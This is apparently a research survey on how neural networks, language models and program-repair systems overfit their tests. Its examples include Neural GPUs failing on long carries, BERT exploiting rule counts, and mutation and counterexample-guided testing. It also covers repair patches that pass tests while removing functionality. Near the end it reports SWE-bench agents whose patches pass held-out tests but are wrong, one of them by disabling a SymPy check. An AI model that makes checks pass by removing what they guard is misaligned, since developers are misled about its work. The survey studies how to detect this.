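Another way to combine easy and hard cases is to train on short inputs first. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, did this with a neural network that, like a cellular automaton, repeatedly applies the same local operations to a grid. But each position in the network's grid holds a list of numbers instead of one bit, and training determines the operations. They trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, mostly moving on to longer numbers once it did well on shorter ones.

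Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks for each result, with different settings and random starting values. The best networks made no errors on any test, including tests with 2,000-bit numbers, about the longest the software could handle, but usually only a few of the 729 worked at that length. An earlier type of network got 88% of additions right at 100 bits and none at 200.

No network could store the answers for 2,000-bit numbers, and a method tuned to 20 bits would probably have failed at a hundred times that length. The result therefore looked like good evidence that the network had learned the general algorithm.

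Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found inputs on which Neural GPUs fail, even though their networks were right on over 99% of random numbers much longer than the training cases. One network multiplied random 100-digit numbers well and gave 4 for 2 × 2, but gave a wrong answer when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. It got 3 × 3 right with the same padding. Another network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when the digits had leading zeros.

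Most of the decimal networks became unreliable at addition when a carry had to pass through seven to nine columns. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9. In 4,999 + 1, for example, the carry starts in the units and passes through two columns. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so long carries are rare. Only about one in 240,000 random pairs of 100-digit numbers produces a carry that passes through at least seven columns, so a random test of ordinary size would almost never include one.

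When two random binary numbers are added, a carry passes through each column it reaches half the time. The networks typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 columns. Even among 2,000-bit numbers, only about one random pair in 2,100 contains such a carry, so a network that can't handle long carries would probably pass a few hundred random tests at that length.

Price and colleagues then added long carries to the 20-digit training cases, and the resulting networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30. They also trained 1,121 decimal networks from different random starting values. About 5% worked up to a carry length of at least 33, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding one that could handle 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

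Carries caused similar trouble for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports on small transformers that had to add 20-digit numbers, which were longer than those in training. Almost all their failures involved at least three carries, with at least two in adjacent columns.

### Guessing the answer to a logic problem

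A model can also fail on ordinary inputs that are no longer than its training cases. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, on simple logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules, such as "Alice is smart" and "If smart, evil", and asks whether a statement follows from them. The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives each and need at most six steps of reasoning.

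They first proved that BERT could in principle solve every such problem, by constructing a set of parameters with which it does so. They then trained it in the usual way on problems generated by two methods. In the first, they chose facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements follow. In the second, they chose at random which statements are true and then picked facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every problem in the space, but with different frequencies.

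| Training problems | Test problems | Accuracy at 0 steps | At 3 steps | At 6 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules chosen first | Rules chosen first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules chosen first | Answers chosen first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers chosen first | Answers chosen first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers chosen first | Rules chosen first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

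The correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on the method used to generate it, so a model that reasoned correctly would have done equally well on problems from both methods. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of problem gave high accuracy on both. Zhang and colleagues then changed the second method slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

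One clue the model used was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a problem with many rules is more likely to have the answer True. Among problems generated by the first method, the answer was True for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until True and False were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. Accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, so the model had been using the number of rules. A new model trained on the balanced problems correctly answered 68.1% of the six-step problems from the second method, up from 57.3%.

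That is still far from reliable, and removing more clues soon requires generating many extra problems. With the first method, the answer is True for 90.8% of problems with exactly 15 facts. If the rules also have a certain average length, the figure is 97.5%, and if there are also 58 rules, it is 99.1%. Balancing True and False answers in that last group would require generating at least 56 times as many problems as are kept. The number of possible clues has no obvious limit, and people may never think of some of them.

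### Language models on larger problems

Work from 2025 and 2026 repeats these tests on large language models, including reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first tested models on an existing benchmark, where the task was to find a path between two points in a network. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 99% of the benchmark's hard problems and DeepSeek's R1 solved 96%.

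These problems have many points but need little search. Rameshkumar and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, which is how many links from the start a search must go to find out which first step leads to the goal. The benchmark's hard problems have an average lookahead below about 1.8. The team generated new problems on networks of one-way links, with lookaheads from 2 to 800. As lookahead increased, every model's accuracy fell abruptly, usually to zero. The fall came at a smaller lookahead when more links led out of the starting point.

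They also put the same problems into words, as facts and rules, and asked only for the next step of the proof. Accuracy on the harder problems settled near one half with two possible next steps and near one quarter with four, the same as random guessing would give.

Most real problems may be easy enough for these models. In one large network of facts from Wikidata, 99% of the pairs of points that Rameshkumar and colleagues analysed had a lookahead of no more than about 100, which is roughly where accuracy began to fall. The models did worse on written mathematical proofs, where their accuracy on the next step collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. Half of the proofs in one collection were longer than 16 lines.

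Newer models do better, but their performance still declined on larger problems in 2026 tests. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) increased the size of nine kinds of puzzle and found that each model's pass rate dropped sharply beyond some size, which depended on the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro had the highest overall pass rate, followed by Gemini 3 Pro. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models multiplied numbers of up to eight digits correctly more than half the time, but all the models failed at 15 digits. Long numbers caused much less trouble in addition, so difficulty does not depend on input length alone.

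### Other reasons for failing on larger inputs

A fall in accuracy on larger inputs doesn't always mean that a model uses a shortcut. It may use a correct method and make occasional mistakes, which add up over a long calculation.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and to write only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. In most errors, the model lined up the two numbers wrongly, carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10.

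For several models, the carrying errors looked roughly like independent accidents, with the same probability p at each borderline column. A sum with n such columns then comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of all columns are borderline. If p, the chance of an error at a borderline column, is 1%, a typical 10-digit sum has two such columns and is correct 98% of the time, while a 100-digit sum has 20 and is correct 82% of the time. A person who knows how to add but makes a mistake at one borderline column in a hundred would show the same decline.

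*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives further evidence that small errors can explain such failures. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. The researchers asked a language model for each move separately, repeating the question until one answer led by a set number of votes, and the system finished the puzzle without an error. A model that fails the whole puzzle in one attempt may still be reliable enough at single moves to solve it this way.

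Models also vary widely in how many steps they can carry out in one reply. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured 2,176 steps on a simple repetitive task for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model can also fail because it reaches the limit on its output length. This was the main cause of failure in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), which tests models on long lists, and raising the limit improved GPT-5.4's results. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked for this and found that the reasoning models rarely reached their limit. When they listed the links of a single unbranched path in the right order, all the models were nearly perfect, so input length was not the obstacle either.

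Writing out the steps can help a network solve longer problems that it would otherwise fail. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) compares networks that answer directly with networks that write out their reasoning. Direct networks trained at a distance of five steps answered "no" to nearly every longer problem whose answer was "yes", while networks that wrote out their reasoning kept their ability to handle longer problems. But written reasoning can also depend on the training distribution. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), models did very well on texts of the length used in training and worse on shorter or longer ones. Some models added or removed text so that their reasoning was the same length as in training.

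### Which change to make

These experiments suggest three ways to look for a distribution-matched program: drawing the cases differently, making them larger, or adding very regular inputs such as padded zeros and long carries. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) combined larger and more regular inputs to study addition in a small language model. Each set of 128 sums, with numbers of two, four or six digits, contained 64 random sums. The other 64 were split equally among sums with no carry, one isolated carry, a carry across every digit, and digits that look as if they will produce a long chain of carries but don't.

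Changing only one property of the test inputs can miss the failure. The Neural GPU passed random tests a hundred times longer than its training cases. In *SATQuest* (2025), a model trained on logic problems in mathematical notation improved on larger, unseen problems. Much less of the improvement carried over when the same kind of problem appeared as a story or in a standard file format. Someone who had varied only the size would have concluded that the training generalised well.

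Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three digits, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated its accuracy at other lengths.

The tester therefore has to guess which change matters. For addition, anyone who knows the usual method can guess that long carries might cause trouble. It is much harder to guess that a network will fail on 2 × 2 with leading zeros but not on 3 × 3, and for a task that nobody knows how to program, the tester may have no known method to guess from.

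## Choosing cases that expose wrong programs

A tester needs about 24 million random cases to be very likely to catch `median_trap`, which is wrong only on (−3, 40, 17), but needs only one case after reading the program's first line. A candidate's code and past failures often show where it might be wrong, and a tester who uses them can find faults that random cases would almost always miss. How well this works depends mostly on what the tester knows about the task.

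### Edge cases and planted faults

An edge case is an input at an extreme of the input space or next to a point where the correct output changes. In the Small Or Large problem, a program must return "small" for whole numbers below 1,000, "large" for 2,000 and above, and an empty string otherwise:

```
def size(n):
    if n < 1000:  return "small"
    if n >= 2000: return "large"
    return ""
```

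The obvious edge cases are 999, 1000, 1999 and 2000. If a programmer writes `n <= 1000` by mistake, the program is wrong only on the input 1000. A tester who draws 1,000 cases uniformly at random from −10,000 to 10,000 has a 95% chance of missing it.

Mutation testing, which Budd and colleagues studied in 1980, measures how well a set of cases catches small mistakes like this one. The tester makes copies of a program, each with one small change, runs the cases on every copy, and counts how many copies fail. For `size`, six natural changes are replacing `<` with `<=`, replacing `>=` with `>`, and raising or lowering either threshold by 1. The cases 0, 1500 and 5000 run every line but catch none of these changes, while the four edge cases catch all six.

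Some changes don't affect a program's behaviour. For whole numbers, `n > 1999` means the same as `n >= 2000`, so no test case can detect replacing one with the other. Someone has to recognise such copies by hand, because no algorithm can always decide whether two programs are equivalent.

A perfect mutation score doesn't rule out a lookup program. `median_table` contains 28 numbers, and changing any one of them by 1 makes it fail one of the instructor's seven tests. The tests therefore catch all 28 planted faults, even though the original table is wrong on more than eight million inputs. Planting the faults in `median_sort` instead doesn't help. The obvious changes are to return position 0 or position 2, and the seven tests catch both, but `median_table` still passes them. Mutation testing only uses wrong programs that are close to the original, which excludes a table of answers when the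 original is a sorting program.

### Evolving the test cases

Testing edge cases requires someone to think of them. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, used a second evolutionary search to look for hard inputs. The task was to find a sorting network for 16 numbers with as few comparators as possible. A general method from 1962 needed 65 comparators. People had reduced this to 63, then 62, and in 1969 to 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

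Hillis first evolved 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each by how many randomly chosen test lists it sorted. To help the search, he started it with 32 comparators that most of the best known networks share. The best network it found had 65 comparators. After the first few generations, nearly all the viable networks sorted most of the test lists, so the scores barely distinguished them.

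He then added a population of test cases. Each member was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and its score was the number of lists that a network at the same position on a grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, the groups that exposed it scored well and multiplied, so networks with that flaw lost their advantage. The best network in these runs had 61 comparators. Runs without evolving tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them were still changing after tens of thousands.

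This experiment measured the size of the networks, not how often they had hidden faults, since a finished 16-input network can be checked completely with lists of zeros and ones. But it shows that chosen inputs can keep guiding a search after random ones have become too easy. The method needs a correct output or a checking rule for every input the second population produces. Sorting has such a rule, but the method would be impractical if a person had to label each new case.

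The two populations can also cycle without making progress. Suppose most of the tests for a median program have a = b. Programs that handle a = b do well, and mutations can break their handling of b = c without lowering their scores. Tests with b = c then become more common, programs adapt to them and stop handling a = b, and the cycle repeats. One remedy is an archive that keeps the best tests and programs from earlier generations as opponents for later ones.

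Another problem when tests and programs evolve together is that one side can become too strong. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being*, point out that it is much easier to produce an unsorted list than a program that can sort it. They illustrate this with two populations of 100-bit strings, one standing in for tests and the other for programs, where a string beats another if it contains more ones. Mutation favoured ones in the tests and zeros in the programs. Both populations reached about 50 ones by generation 150, but then every test beat every program. Since all the programs scored zero, selection could no longer favour the better ones, and they declined to about 25 ones. Without the mutation bias, both populations came close to 100.

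A remedy is to stop giving the highest score to tests that beat everything. If x is the share of programs that a test beats, a method called reduced virulence gives the test a fitness of

2x/v − x²/v²

where v is a setting between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, a test that beats every program scores highest. At v = 0.5, that test scores 0 and a test that beats exactly half of the programs scores 1. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports that such a change seemed to help when evolving sorting networks. Researchers have used a similar rule for the density classification task, where it gives the highest scores to starting rows that half of the cellular automata classify correctly.

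### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing can check a program without the tester knowing the correct outputs. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, reordering three numbers leaves their median the same, and adding 10 to each number raises the median by 10.

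`median_table` fails the second check because it returns 6 for (2, 6, 8) but nothing for (12, 16, 18). A program that returns the smallest of the three numbers passes both checks. It fails a third, which is that reversing the signs of all three inputs should reverse the sign of the output. A program that returns the mean passes all three, but the labelled case (2, 6, 8) with answer 6 would expose it. Checks like these therefore work best alongside some ordinary test cases.

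Sobania and colleagues combined the two in genetic programming in their 2023 study. They used three problems from the 2015 benchmark:

- Count Odds asks for the number of odd values in a list. Appending even numbers must leave the count the same, and appending odd numbers must raise it.
- Grade converts a score to a letter using four thresholds. A higher score must not get a worse grade.
- For Small Or Large, a larger number must not get a smaller label.

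The standard search used 25, 50 or 100 labelled training cases. The combined search used the same cases plus enough relation tests to bring the total to 200. The table shows how many of 100 runs produced a program that passed all 1,000 held-out cases, and what share of the programs that passed training generalised.

| Problem | Labelled cases | General programs, standard | General programs, with relations | Share that generalised, standard | Share that generalised, with relations |
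| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count Odds | 25 | 28 | 20 | 65% | 63% |
| Count Odds | 50 | 46 | 35 | 78% | 81% |
| Count Odds | 100 | 64 | 59 | 91% | 97% |
| Grade | 25 | 4 | 14 | 5% | 19% |
| Grade | 50 | 12 | 15 | 14% | 20% |
| Grade | 100 | 23 | 33 | 28% | 39% |
| Small Or Large | 25 | 2 | 7 | 2% | 12% |
| Small Or Large | 50 | 11 | 25 | 14% | 32% |
| Small Or Large | 100 | 35 | 29 | 38% | 34% |

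The share of passing programs that generalised rose in seven of the nine settings, but the number of general programs rose in only five, because fewer runs passed the harder training. Sobania and colleagues consider the share more important. A user can repeat a failed search, but can't tell whether a passing program is general without many more labelled cases.

Relation tests are easy to produce, but each one helps less than a labelled case. On Grade, 200 labelled cases gave a share of 48%, compared with 39% for 100 labelled cases and 100 relation tests. Adding 800 relation tests to the 200 labelled cases raised the share to 62%.

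The relations for Small Or Large also don't check where the thresholds are. All six faulty versions of `size` satisfy them, because moving a threshold by 1 keeps the labels in the right order.

### Counterexamples from a verifier

A computer can search for an input on which a program fails if it has a complete specification. The usual tool is an SMT solver, which determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For `median_trap`, the conditions require an output that is not the median of the inputs. The program has two paths, and it takes the first only when the inputs are (−3, 40, 17), for which it returns 0. The correct median is 17, so the solver can return these inputs as a counterexample without trying the other eight million.

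Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis uses such a verifier to construct a program:

1. Start with an empty list of cases.
2. Propose a program that is right on every case in the list.
3. Ask the verifier for an input on which the program violates the specification.
4. If there is none, return the program.
5. Otherwise, add that input and its correct output to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose the proposer always picks one of the shortest expressions in a, b, c, min and max that fit the list. For the median, the loop could run like this:

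| Round | Proposed program | Counterexample | Program's output | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `a` | (2, 6, 8) | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | `b` | (6, 8, 2) | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | `min(max(a, c), b)` | (6, 2, 8) | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | `max(min(b, c), a)` | (8, 2, 6) | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | `max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c))` | none | | |

Four cases are enough because each one eliminates the current best guess. If the proposer could write any Python program, it might respond to each counterexample by adding an entry to a table. The verifier would still guarantee that the final program was correct, but the loop might need as many as 8,120,601 counterexamples to reach it. The number of rounds depends on how the proposer chooses each program.

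Genetic programming is hard to pair with a verifier, which only accepts or rejects a program and so would give all wrong programs the same fitness. *Machine Learning and Formal Verification for Acquisition of Knowledge* (Błądek, 2022) describes counterexample-driven genetic programming, which Błądek developed with Krzysztof Krawiec and Jerry Swan to solve this problem. The method turns each counterexample into a training case and scores programs by how many cases they pass. To save time, it sends a program to the verifier only if the program passes a set share of the cases.

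Błądek compared this with a baseline that also verified its programs but replaced each counterexample with a random case, with numbers from −100 to 100. Each run had 500 programs and 30 minutes. The table shows how many of 50 runs succeeded with the best settings for each method.

| Task | Counterexamples | Random cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of three numbers | 100% | 96% |
| Largest of four numbers | 100% | 98% |
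| Are four numbers in ascending order? | 100% | 54% |
| Are five numbers in ascending order? | 100% | 8% |
| Do three numbers form an arithmetic series? | 84% | 2% |
| Do four numbers form an arithmetic series? | 44% | 0% |
| Average over all 16 tasks | 89% | 62% |

Both methods return only verified programs, so the failures are timeouts, not overfitted programs. Random cases do nearly as well on the median, where almost any three numbers are informative, but they do badly when one answer is rare. Five random numbers are in ascending order about once in 120 draws, and four random numbers in this range form an arithmetic series about once in 121,000. A program that always answers no therefore passes nearly all random cases, but the verifier can refute it with an input whose answer is yes.

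Two existing solvers, EUSolver and CVC4, solved all 16 tasks in little more than a second each. The evolutionary method did better on some text tasks. CVC4 failed to solve three tasks about combining first and last names within 30 minutes, while the evolutionary method solved each in at least 98% of runs.

The solvers' programs were often long because the solvers tended to add conditions until they covered every case. For the median, they had 114 and 167 parts, compared with an average of 60 for the evolved programs. The longer programs are just as correct, since the verifier covers the whole input space, but Błądek expects that they would generalise worse if the specification were incomplete.

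Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, used a similar method to find the average of two whole numbers, rounded down. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a sum that is too large loses its leading digit. Their search produced these three programs in turn, where `>> 1` halves a number and drops any remainder:

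```
1.  R = X + Y;     R = R >> 1
2.  T = X >> 1;    R = Y >> 1;    R = T + R
3.  R = X and Y;   T = X xor Y;   T = T >> 1;   R = R + T
```

The solver refuted the first program with a pair of large numbers. With 8 bits, for example, the largest number is 255, so 200 + 100 overflows to 44 and the program returns 22 instead of 150. The second program halves the numbers before adding them, which avoids the overflow but drops the remainder from each odd number. The solver refuted it with two odd numbers. For 3 and 5, for example, the program returns 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4.

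In the third program, `and` keeps the binary digits that X and Y share, and `xor` keeps those in which they differ. X + Y equals twice the first result plus the second, so the program gets the exact average without storing the full sum. The solver proved it correct for every input. A tester who tried only small numbers would have accepted the first program.

Katz and Peled allowed no loops in this experiment, because no method can verify every program that contains them. For programs that must work with any number of inputs or communicating processes, they check particular sizes exhaustively, keep every failure as a test case for later candidates, and accept a program once it has passed enough checks. They also used this approach to find an error in a published protocol for coordinating processes. They evolved different arrangements of processes until the protocol failed on one, then evolved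 a correction.

A verifier can't detect a mistake in the specification. If a specification for sorting had the same gap as GenProg's tests, the loop could return the same empty-list program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.

### Programming by example

Most people who want a small program can't write a specification in logic, but they can give examples. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, fills in a column from one or more examples. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, give a typical pair:

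| Input | Output |
| --- | --- |
| 323-708-7700 | (323) 708-7700 |
| 555.988.0139 | (555) 988.0139 |

One program that fits puts brackets around the first three characters, adds a space and copies everything from the fifth character on. Another puts brackets around the first run of digits, adds a space, skips one character and copies the rest. Many more fit, because a program can find each piece of the output by counting from either end, looking for punctuation or in other ways, and these choices multiply. If the output has ten pieces and a program can produce each piece in 1,000 ways, 10^30 programs fit. Le and colleagues say that such systems handle sets of up to 10^50 programs.

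FlashFill ranks the programs that fit the user's examples and uses the top one, leaving the user to notice any mistakes. John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks, warned that many users would look at a few filled cells and assume that the rest were right.

A distinguishing input is one on which two programs that fit all the examples so far give different outputs. For 44.207.946.0000, the first program above returns "(44.) 07.946.0000" and the second returns "(44) 207.946.0000". The user's answer eliminates at least one program and becomes a new example. The system repeats this until the remaining programs agree on every input. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) credits the idea to *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010). The idea closely resembles Bergadano and Gunetti's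 1996 test generator.

The method needs someone who can give the correct output for particular inputs, but it doesn't need a specification. It can also save work when a specification exists but is hard to check. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), distinguishing inputs can first eliminate the wrong programs, leaving the verifier only one program to check. Without that check, the remaining program is guaranteed to be correct only if the system's language contains a correct program.

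Mayer and colleagues take their questions from the data the user wants to process. In their user study, people who received such questions made significantly fewer errors and took no longer. But if the current file contains only American phone numbers, no question will cover other formats, and the program may fail on a later file that contains them.

### Why a richer language needs more cases

The number of wrong programs that fit a set of examples depends on the language the system searches. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) define the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the language that fit the examples but violate the specification. Adding programs to the language can raise this number but never lower it.

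They also prove that any fixed number of examples is too few to identify every function if the language is rich enough. For example, two yes-or-no inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 16 functions from them to a yes-or-no output. A deterministic system's answer depends only on the examples it has received. If it receives at most one, it has either no example or one of the four input combinations with one of two outputs, which makes nine possibilities. The system can return at most nine different functions, so if the language can express ten, it needs a second example for at least one of them.

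In general, with X possible inputs, Y possible outputs and at most m examples, the limit is

Σ X! Yⁱ / (X − i)!

summed over i from 0 to m. If a language can express more functions than this, every system has some problem that it can't solve with m examples, although a different system could.

Padhi and colleagues tested five tools that run the counterexample loop. The 180 problems asked for loop invariants, conditions that remain true each time a loop repeats and that help to prove a program correct. The team gave each tool six languages of increasing richness. For one problem, a tool called LoopInvGen produced these results:

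| The language allows | Rounds | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| equality only | no solution | |
| also greater than and less than | 19 | 0.32 s |
| also addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| also multiplication by constants | 57 | 2.48 s |
| also multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| arbitrary whole-number arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

The tool found the same invariant with the richest language as with the one that allowed multiplication only by constants, but the richest language took 31 more rounds. Many of the intermediate guesses in that language were complicated conditions that happened to fit the examples so far.

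When LoopInvGen took longer with a richer language, it needed more rounds in 27% of cases and the same number in 67%. The larger search alone probably explains the delay in the 67%, so overfitting was not the main reason for the slowdown overall. With a richer language, each of the five tools also failed on some problems that it could solve with a simpler one. Running copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different language, and accepting the first verified answer reduced the failures for all five.

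In these experiments, overfitting caused delays but not wrong answers, because the verifier rejected every program that violated the specification. A system that has only a user's two or three examples can't reject those programs and may return one of them.

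## Bug fixes that pass the tests and are wrong

An automated program repair system receives a faulty program and its tests, at least one of which fails. It searches for a change to the program, called a patch, that makes every test pass.

Suppose a banking program should refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance and then return the balance that remains:

```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance: return balance
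    return balance - amount
```

This version also refuses a customer who tries to withdraw the full balance. It passes a test that withdraws 20 from a balance of 50 and expects 30, but fails one that withdraws 50 from 50 and expects 0. Changing `>=` to `>` fixes it. Deleting the whole check also makes both tests pass, but then a customer with 50 can withdraw 80.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the correct output on every test, and correct if it removes the fault. Both patches to `withdraw` are plausible, but only the first is correct.

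### GenProg's patches

GenProg, which once repaired a sorting program by making it return an empty list, looks for patches with genetic programming. According to Smith and colleagues, it starts with random patches to the statements that run during failing tests. It can delete code or copy code from elsewhere in the same program. A patch's fitness is a weighted count of the tests it passes. On `withdraw`, GenProg could always delete the check, but it could produce the version with `>` only if a suitable line already existed elsewhere in the program.

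GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 faults in C programs such as the PHP interpreter. Qi and colleagues re-examined GenProg's published patches and those of two related systems, RSRepair (which searches at random) and AE (which searches in a fixed order).

| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only remove functionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
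| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches were not even plausible, because the scripts that ran the tests often didn't check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. The script that checked the results of the PHP tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a success.

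GenProg's five correct patches repaired only two of the 105 faults. Nearly all its plausible patches amounted to deleting one piece of code or making a function return early. Often the test that exposed a fault was the only one that used the faulty feature, and the patch removed that feature. In libtiff, for example, the patches removed a faulty check for numeric overflow, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

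Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early return. Kali found plausible patches for 27 faults and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. Kali's much simpler search did at least as well, which suggests that GenProg's evolutionary search added nothing on these faults.

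Better tests did not help GenProg find more correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the faults, all of them wrong. After they added tests to expose those as well, it produced no patches.

One likely reason is that GenProg could express few correct patches. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and GenProg could express only three of those 20. The fitness score also gave the search little guidance. For most faults, the unpatched program failed only one test, so it already scored one short of the maximum, and there was no intermediate score to mark partial progress.

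A search that can reach a correct patch may still find a wrong one first. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Long and Rinard on two later repair systems, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Allowing more kinds of change could result in fewer correct repairs, because the search stopped at a wrong patch before reaching a correct one.

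### Repairing student programs

Qi and colleagues had to judge each patch by hand, but Smith and colleagues measured overfitting automatically, using the homework programs and the two independent test sets described at the start of this report. They ran GenProg and RSRepair on 778 faulty submissions for six exercises, including the median, using the instructor's tests to guide the repairs. They then checked the patches against the KLEE-generated tests, which had been held out.

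Each system found a patch that passed its repair tests for nearly 60% of the programs. The median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

To measure the effect of weaker repair tests, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the instructor's tests. The patches passed more held-out tests when the systems had more repair tests, though the relationship was loose.

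The origin of the tests mattered more. When the two sets swapped roles, so that the systems repaired programs with KLEE's tests and the instructor's tests judged the result, the patches generalised much worse. KLEE's tests exercise every branch of the instructor's solution, but in none of its six median cases does the first number lie strictly between the other two. This program, which never returns `a`, therefore passes all six:

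```
def median_two(a, b, c):
    return min(b, c) if a <= b else max(b, c)
```

It fails two of the instructor's seven tests, (6, 2, 8) and (6, 8, 2). The instructor had divided the possible inputs into kinds and chosen a test from each, which protects better against programs that look nothing like the reference solution.

Students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests each submission passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final versions often failed KLEE's tests, and neither repair system overfitted significantly less than the students. The programs are tiny (the instructor's solutions have 13 to 24 lines), so the percentages are weak evidence about large software.

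### AI agents and real software issues

SWE-bench, released in 2023, judges AI agents working on large programs in a similar way. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem that its developers later fixed, and has to write a patch. The benchmark then runs tests from the developers' fix. Some must fail before the patch and pass after it, and others must pass both times, to check that the patch broke nothing.

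The agent never sees these tests, so they are held-out cases, whereas GenProg's search used its tests to choose a patch. But there are few of them, and developers wrote them to check one particular fix. Wu and colleagues point out that if a test fails before the developers' fix and passes after it, this shows only that the test can distinguish those two versions of the program.

Most audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software developers reviewed 1,699. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the 1,699 for tests that might reject a valid fix, but did not look for tests that might accept a wrong one. Weak tests could therefore remain in the set.

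In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches from three agents. They first ran all of each project's tests, since the benchmark runs only the test files the developers changed along with their fix. They then had a language model write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix behaved differently, and inspected a sample of the differences by hand.

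One of the wrong patches closely resembles the deletion of the check in `withdraw`. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected points with real ones. The agent turned the check off in that mode, so SymPy then accepted both.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best submissions. They had a language model add tests for code that the fix affects, then write wrong variants of the developers' fix that passed every test so far, and finally write tests that reject those variants. The method combines mutation testing with a search for counterexamples.

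*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tests with formal specifications of what each fix must do, and looks for inputs on which a test-passing patch by Claude Opus 4.8 violates its specification.

| Audit | Patches from | Basis for judging them | Share of passing patches found wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | three agents | all of the project's tests | 7.8% |
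| Wang and colleagues | the same agents | new tests and inspection of a sample | about 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | 30 submissions | added tests | 19.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | formal specifications | about 25% |

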